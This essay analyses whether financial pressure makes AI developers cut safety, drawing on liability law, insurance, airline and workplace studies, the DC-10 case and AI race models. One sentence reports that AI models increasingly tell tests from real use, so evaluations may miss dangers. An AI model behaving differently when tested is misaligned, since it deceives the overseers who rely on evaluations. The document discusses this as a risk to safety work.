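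An AI accident may hurt strangers, who, unlike lenders, didn't choose to deal with the company. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies "judgment proof" people and firms, those that can't pay for all the harm a court holds them responsible for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage just like one that does $30,000. Shavell proved that if courts make injurers pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all. Above that point, they take more care the more they own.

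A later paper, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), illustrates the effect with an example, whose figures are treated here as millions of dollars. An accident would do $100 million of harm, and a $2.49 million precaution would reduce its probability from 15 to 10 percent. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $5 million of harm on average. A firm with $50 million can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it $2.5 million on average, which is just enough for the firm to take it. A firm with $20 million would save only $1 million, so it won't take the precaution.

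A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives poor firms a stronger incentive. The firm with $20 million escapes liability altogether if it takes the precaution. The precaution costs $2.49 million and removes a 15 percent chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of $3 million. But a court has to know what proper care would have been, which is hard to say for a new technology.

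Being close to insolvency also makes precautions slightly cheaper. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that a firm might have lost the money it spends on precautions to accident victims anyway. If a firm has a 20 percent chance of an accident that takes everything it has, a dollar of precaution effectively costs its owners about 80 cents. At 1 percent, it costs them 99 cents, so this effect does little to prevent rare disasters.

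### Which failure the firm fears

Large AI developers can pay for more harm than they could a year ago. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, but that many start-ups might not. Anthropic has since raised enough that paying $20 billion would take only about a tenth of its cash. The same payment would take more than 60 percent of the cash OpenAI was on course to hold at the end of 2026, not counting new funding.

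Trout considers the race for market share a bigger problem than a shortage of assets, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Owners care about a firm's future profits as well as its current assets. In a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, this concern for future profits can make a firm more or less careful. A firm mainly in danger of failing because of low profits takes even less care than its lack of assets would suggest, while one mainly in danger of failing because of an accident may take more care than is best for society.

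AI start-ups probably worry more about falling behind than about rare accidents, as Trout argues. That could change after a first serious accident, because every developer would then have seen what liability can do to a firm.

### What can keep a struggling firm careful

A developer's business customers may pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. An agency loses money and reputation when its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, so the agencies are willing to pay the developer for a safer model or to train the model further themselves. In the paper's analysis, the cost of accidents falls as the amount of safety training data grows. If twice the data halves that cost, agencies whose accidents are four times as expensive will want twice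 as much data.

Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer has a weaker incentive, because it pays for its own safety work but has to share the benefit. Suppose $30 million of work would save ten agencies $5 million each. If bargaining gives the developer half of the $50 million saving, it would get only $25 million, so it doesn't do the work.

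Customers' demand for safety protects other people only by accident. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the agencies in it have no reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers. Customers also have to be able to recognise a safer AI model. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss dangers. Finally, a developer with six months of money left gains only six months of higher fees from being safer, unless customers pay in advance.

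Investors can have a similar influence. Unlike Alphabet, a developer that must keep selling shares has good reason to fear an accident that scares buyers away. But this influence depends on investors learning of the accident while the developer still needs their money, and blaming that developer rather than the whole industry. Trout considers it unclear whether investors would abandon a start-up that incurred a large liability or put in more money to save it. The same investors may also leave if growth is slow, which gives the developer a reason to hurry.

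Financial distress is expensive in itself, because a firm has to pay lawyers and renegotiate its debts. Gilpatric and Butler argue in *Debt Matters* that firms therefore try to reduce the expected cost of distress even when they are not near default. So a developer with enough money for two years may be more careful than a rich one. The effect disappears once distress is almost certain, because being careful no longer helps the firm avoid the cost.

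A shortage of money may also prevent a developer from building its most dangerous systems. Suppose a developer makes four large training runs a year, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to an accident. The yearly risk is about 8 percent. If it can afford only two runs and does less testing, raising the risk of each to 3 percent, the yearly risk falls to about 6 percent. But if the risk of each run rises to 5 percent, the yearly risk rises to almost 10 percent. A developer that stops training can also still cause harm by selling its existing models with fewer limits.

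Managers' interests differ from owners' because their careers continue after the firm has closed. Suppose the 100 in the main example stands for $10 billion and W is zero, so cutting safety gains the owners $800 million on average. A manager with 0.1 percent of the shares would gain $800,000. If an accident would end a career worth another $5 million, the 20 percent risk costs the manager $1 million on average, and full safety is better for the manager. A founder with 10 percent of the shares would gain $80 million, so the same loss would hardly matter.

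This protection works only if outsiders can find out who made the decision. Managers can also damage their reputations by missing the goal, and a board that wants an early release can replace a manager who refuses.

### What a richer competitor does

By the same arithmetic, a rich competitor should usually be careful. If a miss would leave it with 80, full safety is worth 88 and less safety is worth 73.6. It can afford to spend longer on testing, and it has even less reason to hurry if a rival is about to run out of money.

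A firm may still cut safety to move faster if an early success would put its rival out of business. Trout mentions that leading firms in a financially distressed industry might take large risks to eliminate competitors. Suppose removing the rival would raise the value of success from 100 to 300. For a firm with a continuation value of 80, full safety is then worth 168 and less safety 169.6, so even that firm gains slightly by cutting safety. The incentive is strongest when an early release could prevent the rival from raising its next funding round, and weak when the rival would probably run out of money anyway.

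Wealth can also reduce how much a firm loses in an accident. If a rich firm's other businesses would leave it worth 75 after an accident, cutting safety is worth 88.6, slightly more than full safety, even when success is worth only 100. Liability reduces this incentive because a rich firm can pay its victims in full.

### Insurance

If a firm can't pay for the harm it may cause, a government can require it to buy insurance. Few such firms would buy it by choice. Shavell points out that if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for harm they would never have had to cover.

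Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay in advance for more of the damage it may do. In an example from Shavell, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person would pay $1,000 on average. Insurance for $500,000 costs $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful the person is and adjusts the premium accordingly, reducing the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the person $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

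Insurance can lead a firm to cut safety if the insurer can't observe how safe the firm is. Suppose success is worth 100 to a firm and a miss 33, which is just enough for it to prefer full safety. The insurer expects the firm to cut safety, so it charges 10 for cover of 50. After paying the premium, the firm values success at 90 and a miss at 23. Full safety is now worth 49.8 and less safety 50.6, so the firm cuts safety, as the insurer expected.

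Trout, who works at a company that insures AI, thinks insurers can also reduce risk by demanding particular tests, carrying out inspections, or refusing cover. A general requirement to buy insurance would probably achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they own together.

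Ordinary insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. OpenAI plans to burn that much cash in less than two days in 2027, so the premium would be a small expense. The premium alone wouldn't deter a developer that expects to gain billions by hurrying, so the scheme's value would depend on whether the insurer could delay an unsafe release.

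Insurance works poorly for a nearly insolvent firm because it may be unable to pay the premium. Shavell notes that firms can sometimes borrow against future profits, but this one has probably run out of lenders. If it cannot pay, a government that enforces the insurance rule must close it. That removes a dangerous competitor, but other firms will anticipate the same treatment. If a firm expects to lose its insurance, and therefore its licence, for missing a goal, its W may fall from 35 to 20, and it will cut safety to meet the goal.

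Shavell thinks such requirements tend to do more harm than good when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, because customers already take the danger into account when they buy. The case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest for accidents that hurt outsiders.

### Guarantees and safety funds

A financial guarantee is money that a firm deposits in advance and loses if it causes an accident. In the main example, a firm with no continuation value gains 8 by cutting safety. A 20 percent chance of losing a deposit of 40 is an expected loss of 8, so a deposit above 40 would deter the firm.

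A firm that keeps 40 in its own bank account and would lose it in an accident has as much reason to be careful as one that has put 40 into a deposit. The deposit helps mainly because the owners can't pay it out to themselves before a late accident appears. It therefore has to stay in place for years after a release, even if the firm closes. If the owners could also sell their shares in time, the deposit would have to be above 100.

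A firm that is almost out of money can't make such a deposit. It may find a bank to guarantee the payment, but then the bank, not the owners, would lose the money. Unless the bank supervises the firm or takes collateral from the owners, the owners are as tempted as before. Trout also objects that requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets to operate brings more of them close to forced closure.

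A ring-fenced safety fund is money that a firm can spend only on safety, ideally held in a trust that its creditors can't reach. If the laboratory with $6 billion put $900 million into such a fund, it could pay for 18 months of safety work at $50 million a month. The remaining $5.1 billion would cover its other costs of $450 million a month for just over 11 months, compared with 12 if it had kept all its money together. The fund would shorten the laboratory's runway by less than a month and keep the safety staff at work for more than six months after the rest of the money had gone.

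But a fund can't stop managers from ignoring the staff it pays for. It prevents cuts to testing and staff, though managers are more tempted to release early or weaken the limits on use. The people who control the fund would need the power to delay a release. The laboratory also has to create the fund early, because once it has only $500 million left, it can't pay for 18 months of safety work.

Another financial penalty does little to deter a firm that is already nearly insolvent, since its owners have almost nothing left to lose. It looks more promising to have someone else decide what to release, as a court or creditors may in a bankruptcy. *Down the Tubes* (Ohlrogge, 2023) found that firms released more excess pollution as they approached bankruptcy but complied much better after filing.

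The alternative is to make failure less costly. If a buyer promises to pay 30 for the staff and equipment of a firm that would otherwise be worthless after a miss, W rises just above the threshold and the owners do better with full safety. The buyer would have to keep the right to withdraw after an accident and would have to hold back part of the price until late accidents have had time to appear.

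## Evidence on financial pressure and safety

Firms in financial trouble often have poor safety records, but that doesn't show that a lack of money caused their accidents. Suppose an airline loses money in the year one of its aircraft crashes. It may have neglected maintenance because it was losing money, or it may have lost money because the crash frightened passengers away. Bad management could also have caused both the losses and the crash.

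Good evidence needs a measure of financial strain that poor safety did not cause. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, describe the ideal experiment, in which a researcher gives extra money to one of two identical firms, chosen at random, and then compares their injury rates. Since nobody can do this to real companies, economists look for events, such as a new tax law, that change some firms' finances for reasons unrelated to safety. A simpler precaution is to compare each year's accidents with the previous year's finances, which those accidents can't have affected.

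Researchers also need a measure of safety that firms can't easily hide. Crashes are hard to conceal, but they are so rare that chance can obscure any effect of financial pressure. Minor incidents are more common, but a careful firm may report more of them than a careless one.

### Airlines

Early studies of airlines found no effect of financial pressure on safety. In 1986 the economist Devra Golbe compared 11 large US domestic airlines in 1963–66 and 1967–70. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the relationship was not statistically significant, according to *Fear of Flying*, Rose's 1991 review of research on airline safety.

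A larger study did find an effect. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), it had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

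The main estimate is only on the edge of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it unlikely that the link between profit and safety arose just because some airlines had managers who were good at both.

Golbe's result doesn't contradict this. Her sample covered at most 88 airline-years (one airline in one year), compared with 726 in Rose's. With about an eighth of the data, her uncertainty would be nearly three times as large as Rose's, and larger than the effect Rose estimated. Evans's 1989 study of about 100 airlines produced almost the same estimate as Rose's.

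The effect of margins on accidents seems to come mostly from smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. This may be because large airlines can raise money more easily, or because regulators watch them more closely. The difference is sharper for incidents, which are dangerous events without serious injury or damage. One extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but with more at the largest. The result for the largest airlines is hard to interpret, because a richer airline may just be better at reporting incidents.

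Debt can improve how an airline invests, but it can also make the owners less careful. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, found that the benefit to investment was stronger at financially healthy airlines, while the loss of care was stronger at struggling ones. Cohn and Wardlaw describe the study's link between debt and accidents as limited to airlines with negative equity, which owe more than they own. The theory of risk-shifting predicts such a link at these airlines.

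A later study suggests that poorer airlines are not always less safe. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, he found them safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10 percent gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Rose couldn't have found this pattern with her model, which assumes that accidents change in only one direction as profits rise.

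Madsen's pattern makes sense if managers cut corners when they are close to a target. An airline can make up a $5 million shortfall by postponing some maintenance, but not a $500 million one. In the earlier worked example, too, cutting safety was worthwhile only if it raised the firm's chance of reaching its goal by enough. If that is the explanation, a developer that is nearly able to release a model before its next funding round may be more dangerous than one with no hope of doing so.

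Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, also found that airlines' service, measured by mishandled baggage and late arrivals, got worse in financial distress and improved again in bankruptcy. Their analysis allowed for the possibility that poor service causes distress. Ohlrogge similarly found that pollution fell after firms filed for bankruptcy. Airlines face the same temptation to skimp on baggage handling as on safety, because it saves money now and loses customers later, though lost bags aren't a safety problem.

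### Factories, mines and product recalls

Workplace injuries are common enough to give much more precise results than crashes. Cohn and Wardlaw used US government records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6 percent higher the following year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5 percent. A workplace with 350 employees and an average injury rate has about 14 injuries a year, so the 5.6 percent increase adds less than one.

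These figures compare each workplace with itself in other years. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they probably didn't drive companies to borrow. The same comparison showed no relationship between injuries and either cash flow or cash holdings.

Cohn and Wardlaw then looked for sudden changes in cash that had nothing to do with injuries, and found three:

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Estimated fall in injuries for one standard deviation more cash flow |
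|---|---|---|
| A 2004 law briefly cut the tax on foreign profits brought home from 35 to 5.25 percent | Companies with foreign profits gained | 8.7% |
| Credit markets froze in 2007 and 2008 | Companies with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% |
| Oil prices rose and fell sharply in the 2000s | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies gained, then lost | 8.4% |

None of the three results is convincing alone. Injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the credit crisis. The oil comparison rests on 150 affected workplaces owned by only 19 companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, the effect of the tax law was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. But the three events affected mostly different companies, and unrelated flaws are unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same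 direction.

However, a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it did not compare firms with themselves over time. A firm can also cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule, such as by giving new staff too little training.

Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain level. If a firm breaks one, its lenders gain more power over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs harms workplace safety. This is a reason not to rely on creditors to restrain a struggling AI developer. A bankruptcy court may protect outsiders, but lenders who want their money back may push the developer to release a system early.

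Safety can also get worse when money is plentiful. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, whose revenue depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. Stopping work for a repair costs a mine more when each ton of ore is worth more. But injuries fell when price changes gave a mine extra cash without affecting the value of its own output. A shortage of money therefore seems to make mines more dangerous, but the rush to produce during a boom has a larger effect.

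AI developers risk running out of money and also lose sales when they delay. OpenAI's sales were growing fast while it struggled to raise money, so a week's delay cost it revenue and used up some of its remaining cash. A study that compared only its finances with its safety record would not separate the effects of these two pressures.

Defective products follow a similar pattern to injuries. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. They also used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they found worse results at firms with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began.

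Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, though, because someone has to decide to announce them. A firm that hides a defect looks safer in the data than one that admits it. In the best-known case of a dangerous airliner door, that of the DC-10, the manufacturer and the regulator agreed to handle the defect through service bulletins instead of a mandatory public order.

### The TriStar and the DC-10

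In 1966 American Airlines asked manufacturers for a wide-body airliner smaller than Boeing's 747. Lockheed responded with the TriStar and McDonnell Douglas with the DC-10, and the designs were so alike that passengers could easily confuse them. Both had three engines, one of them in the tail, and typically carried around 250 to 300 passengers.

American Airlines ordered the DC-10 in February 1968. Lockheed cut the TriStar's price and within weeks had orders for 144. McDonnell Douglas might have given up, but in April United Airlines chose the DC-10, and both programmes continued. The airlines benefited from the competition because each manufacturer had to offer low prices and early delivery.

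Lockheed built 250 TriStars, and McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers. Lockheed had told Congress that it would break even at about 200 aircraft. In 1973 the economist Uwe Reinhardt calculated that it would need to sell closer to 500 to earn a normal return on its investment. If the DC-10's costs were similar, the combined sales of 696 aircraft were enough to support only one of the two companies.

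Lockheed depended on a single engine supplier, Britain's Rolls-Royce, which had promised a new engine, the RB211, at a fixed price. By September 1970 the engine's development costs had reached about £170 million, almost twice the original estimate, and each engine would cost more to build than Lockheed had agreed to pay. The lightweight carbon-fibre fan blades had also failed a test that simulated hitting a bird. On 4 February 1971 Rolls-Royce went into receivership, and the British government nationalised its aero-engine business. Rolls-Royce had a customer and an engine that later sold well, but it ran out of money before it could finish the engine.

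Lockheed was in danger too. It had already lost heavily on military contracts, especially the C-5 transport aircraft, and it now had airframes without engines. The British government would pay for the engine only if it knew that Lockheed would survive, and Lockheed's banks wouldn't lend more without a guarantee. In the summer of 1971 Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of loans, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in the Senate. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government earned about $30 million in fees.

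The rescue saved Lockheed but prolonged a contest that neither manufacturer could win. Lockheed competed for another ten years, lost about $2.5 billion on the TriStar and then stopped making airliners.

### The DC-10's cargo door

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, which left more room for freight. Air pressure inside a plane holds an inward-opening door shut but pushes an outward-opening one open, so only the latches kept the DC-10's cargo doors closed. If one came off at altitude, the air in the hold would rush out, and the pressure in the cabin above could collapse the floor, which contained the cables that controlled the tail.

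Convair, a division of General Dynamics, designed and built the doors as a subcontractor. McDonnell Douglas told it to use electric latches instead of hydraulic ones because American Airlines wanted something lighter and simpler to maintain. *Destination Disaster* (1976), by the journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, describes a 1969 draft analysis in which Convair's engineers showed how a door might appear locked and then open in flight. McDonnell Douglas did not include this analysis in what it sent to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

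In May 1970 a door on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 blew open during a pressure test on the ground, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The company dismissed the result, blaming the mechanic who had closed the door, and added a small vent that was supposed to stay open unless the latches were secure. The designers of the Soviet N1 rocket had skipped their ground test altogether, partly to save money.

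On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed in Detroit and all 67 people on board survived. Two weeks later, Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, warned in a memo that more doors would inevitably come open over the next 20 years, and that he expected this would usually destroy the aircraft.

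The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended a better lock and vents to protect the floor. The FAA could have made changes compulsory through an airworthiness directive. Instead, its head, John Shaffer, agreed informally with Jackson McGowen, president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, that the company would send airlines service bulletins recommending changes to the door, but the bulletins did not include the floor vents.

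One bulletin called for a metal support plate that would stop baggage handlers from forcing the door handle down when the latches hadn't closed. An aircraft then at the factory in California left for Turkish Airlines in December 1972 without the plate, although inspectors had stamped the work as complete in its records. On 3 March 1974, its rear cargo door came off soon after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died. The FAA required changes to both the doors and the floors only after this crash.

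The companies had clear commercial motives. McDonnell Douglas accepted the electric latches to please its first customer. Lockheed's TriStar had entered service only seven weeks before the Windsor accident, so a public order to fix the DC-10 would have helped Lockheed's salesmen at a bad time for McDonnell Douglas. At Convair, Applegate's superior agreed with most of the facts in his memo but worried that raising the matter might leave Convair paying for the changes. Convair did not press McDonnell Douglas any further.

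None of these motives required anyone to be running out of money. McDonnell Douglas was profitable, with large military sales, and could certainly have paid for a small metal plate. The false stamps on the aircraft's records can't have saved it much money. Convair was concerned about which company would pay, which doesn't suggest that neither could. Exhaustion explains very little if the test is whether more money on ordinary terms would have changed the decision. Competition, a lenient regulator and careless inspection at the factory explain more.

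Lockheed fits the theory that financial pressure reduces safety less well. It came much closer to bankruptcy, yet none of the TriStar's major crashes resulted from a known design fault that Lockheed had left unrepaired. Based only on the two companies' finances in 1971, one would have expected the TriStar to be the more dangerous aircraft. However, two companies are too few to prove anything, and government scrutiny during the rescue may have made Lockheed more careful.

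The loan guarantee may have affected the DC-10 indirectly. If one senator had voted the other way, Lockheed would probably have failed the year before the Windsor accident. McDonnell Douglas would then have had less reason to fear bad publicity, though it might also have felt less need to satisfy its customers.

### An experiment with no budgets to exhaust

Laboratory experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a simple technology race online, each as a company competing with one other company.

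In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and players who tied split the prize.

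For players who won or tied, Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. Those who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and those who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The payoffs explain why the rival's behaviour matters so much. As an illustration, take a nine-round race between players who always make the same choice:

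| Maximum risk | Rival always Safe: payoff from Safe | Rival always Safe: payoff from Unsafe | Rival always Unsafe: payoff from Safe | Rival always Unsafe: payoff from Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

Playing Unsafe against a safe rival is the better choice only when the maximum risk is 10 percent. If the rival is also unsafe, it is still slightly better even at 90 percent, because a safe player is then certain to lose the race.

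Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group later.

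The table makes the similarity between the two higher-risk groups less surprising. A player who considered only these two plans would copy the rival at both 60 and 90 percent. That can't fully explain the result, since real players could mix their choices, but it suggests that the comparison was a weak test of whether risk matters.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the planned tests. This is a reasonable way to find ideas, but it is more likely to find patterns due to chance. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest pattern was that people copied unsafe rivals. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 1.8.

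The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns shows the causal effect of one round's choice on the next.

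The rules may also have created part of the effect. Since only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, a player far behind who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. A real developer that trails its rivals can still cause an accident and suffer for it.

The experiment provides no evidence about the effects of running out of resources, because players had no budget. They couldn't borrow or quit, and those who fell behind stayed in until the end. To test these effects, an experimenter could give players different amounts of money at random, charge them for each round and remove anyone who couldn't pay. If poorer players chose Unsafe more often at the same position in the race, the difference would be due to their budgets. This would come close to the ideal experiment that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, though the subjects would be people who had learned the rules of a game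 rather than company directors.

### What AI developers have changed

Several AI developers reduced their testing or weakened their safety commitments in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, when it had previously given them several months. People involved blamed the pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

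Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced an investment of up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round ever. So it wasn't about to run out of money, although it had yet to receive most of the investment, and part of it depended on changing the company's legal structure. The report also fits the view that OpenAI was hurrying to stay ahead of its rivals, or that its tests really had become faster. Outsiders can't tell from published information which of these explanations is right.

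OpenAI was more explicit about competition in the safety framework it revised the same month. It wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it did not list running short of money as a reason to do so. It promised to relax them only after confirming that the risks had changed, and to announce the decision publicly.

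Google, by comparison, had no financial trouble, so a lack of cash can't explain its delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Google made the model available in March 2025 without one and published it only weeks later. It called the early release experimental.

Anthropic loosened its safety policy when it had plenty of money. In 2023 it had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures in place. In February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, it replaced that promise with a more flexible policy that relies more on publishing its plans and risk assessments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. But Anthropic still needed much more money for its computing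 contracts, and a promise that could halt training might have made investors harder to persuade, so finance can't be ruled out as a secondary motive.

OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team that February and moved its members to other jobs. The team had a handful of people, and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. The saving would have been trivial for a company that announced its largest investment yet in the same month.

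Heavy losses and weak safety practice coincided most clearly at xAI. In May 2025 it missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework, and in July it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. Press reports at the time put its cash burn at about $1 billion a month. But xAI had just raised $10 billion in debt and equity, it was a newcomer trying to catch up, and Musk had advertised its chatbot as less restricted than others. Any of these could have led to the same decisions.

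Developers have also added precautions while losing money. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements. A California law passed in September 2025, for instance, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A developer under financial strain may therefore publish more than it used to, even if it tests less.

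No study has shown that financial strain caused an AI developer to reduce safety. The recorded changes fit competition better, since several came soon after large investments or from companies with ample profits, and the developers cited their rivals in statements about the changes. These statements are weak evidence, because a company would rather blame its competitors than admit to being short of money. Journalists also mostly cover the largest developers, which are the best funded, so cuts at small laboratories about to close may have gone unnoticed.

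The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 could provide a better test. It made raising money harder for OpenAI but hardly affected Alphabet's ability to pay for its next model, much as the 2008 crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due that year. A researcher could compare how testing changed at developers that had to raise money and at those that didn't. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic, so the comparison would have to separate the effect of the money shortage from the effect of pressure to catch up.

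The researcher would need to know how many days testers had with each model and how many people worked on safety, but developers don't routinely publish either figure. There are also very few developers to compare. Cohn and Wardlaw studied more than 2,000 companies and found effects of only about 5 to 12 percent. With a dozen developers, one reorganisation or delayed release could produce a larger difference by chance.

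## How one competitor's exhaustion affects the rest when a disaster would hit everyone

A disaster at one AI developer could destroy the others, either because governments shut down the industry or because nobody survives. Each developer therefore has an interest in how fast and how carefully its rivals work. When one developer runs out of money, the rest may slow down because they have one fewer rival, or speed up because the prize looks closer.

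### Removing one team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever levels the losers chose. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

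The teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At the maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams with enmity e, the maximum capability is μ, and no team knows its own capability or any rival's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). Each team chooses a lower safety level when there are more teams, because it is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by being careless.

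Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. With maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

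Losing one team lowers the risk in every column, but by much less when many teams remain. Knowing more raises the risk in every row.

Losing a team can instead raise the risk of disaster when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 4, going from three teams to two raises the risk from 3.1 to 4.7 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams.

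In these figures all teams are alike, but exhaustion doesn't remove competitors at random. Suppose every team knows that the three capabilities are 1.8, 1.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety level then equals its lead over the second team, which is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. That chance stays the same if the weakest team runs out of money, but if the second team does, the lead grows to 1.3 and the leader can choose full safety. By this reasoning, losing a developer like OpenAI, which is short of money but close to the frontier, would matter more than losing several small laboratories.

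### What happens to the loser's resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total, more of it goes into speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to end in catastrophe once somebody builds it. If a failed firm's chips and staff pass to its rivals, the total stays the same but fewer firms share it, so less of it should go into speed.

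The failed firm's investors may also move their money to the survivors. In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then fund both speed and safety, but the effect reverses above a critical number of firms. An exit that makes the survivors richer is therefore more reassuring when few firms remain.

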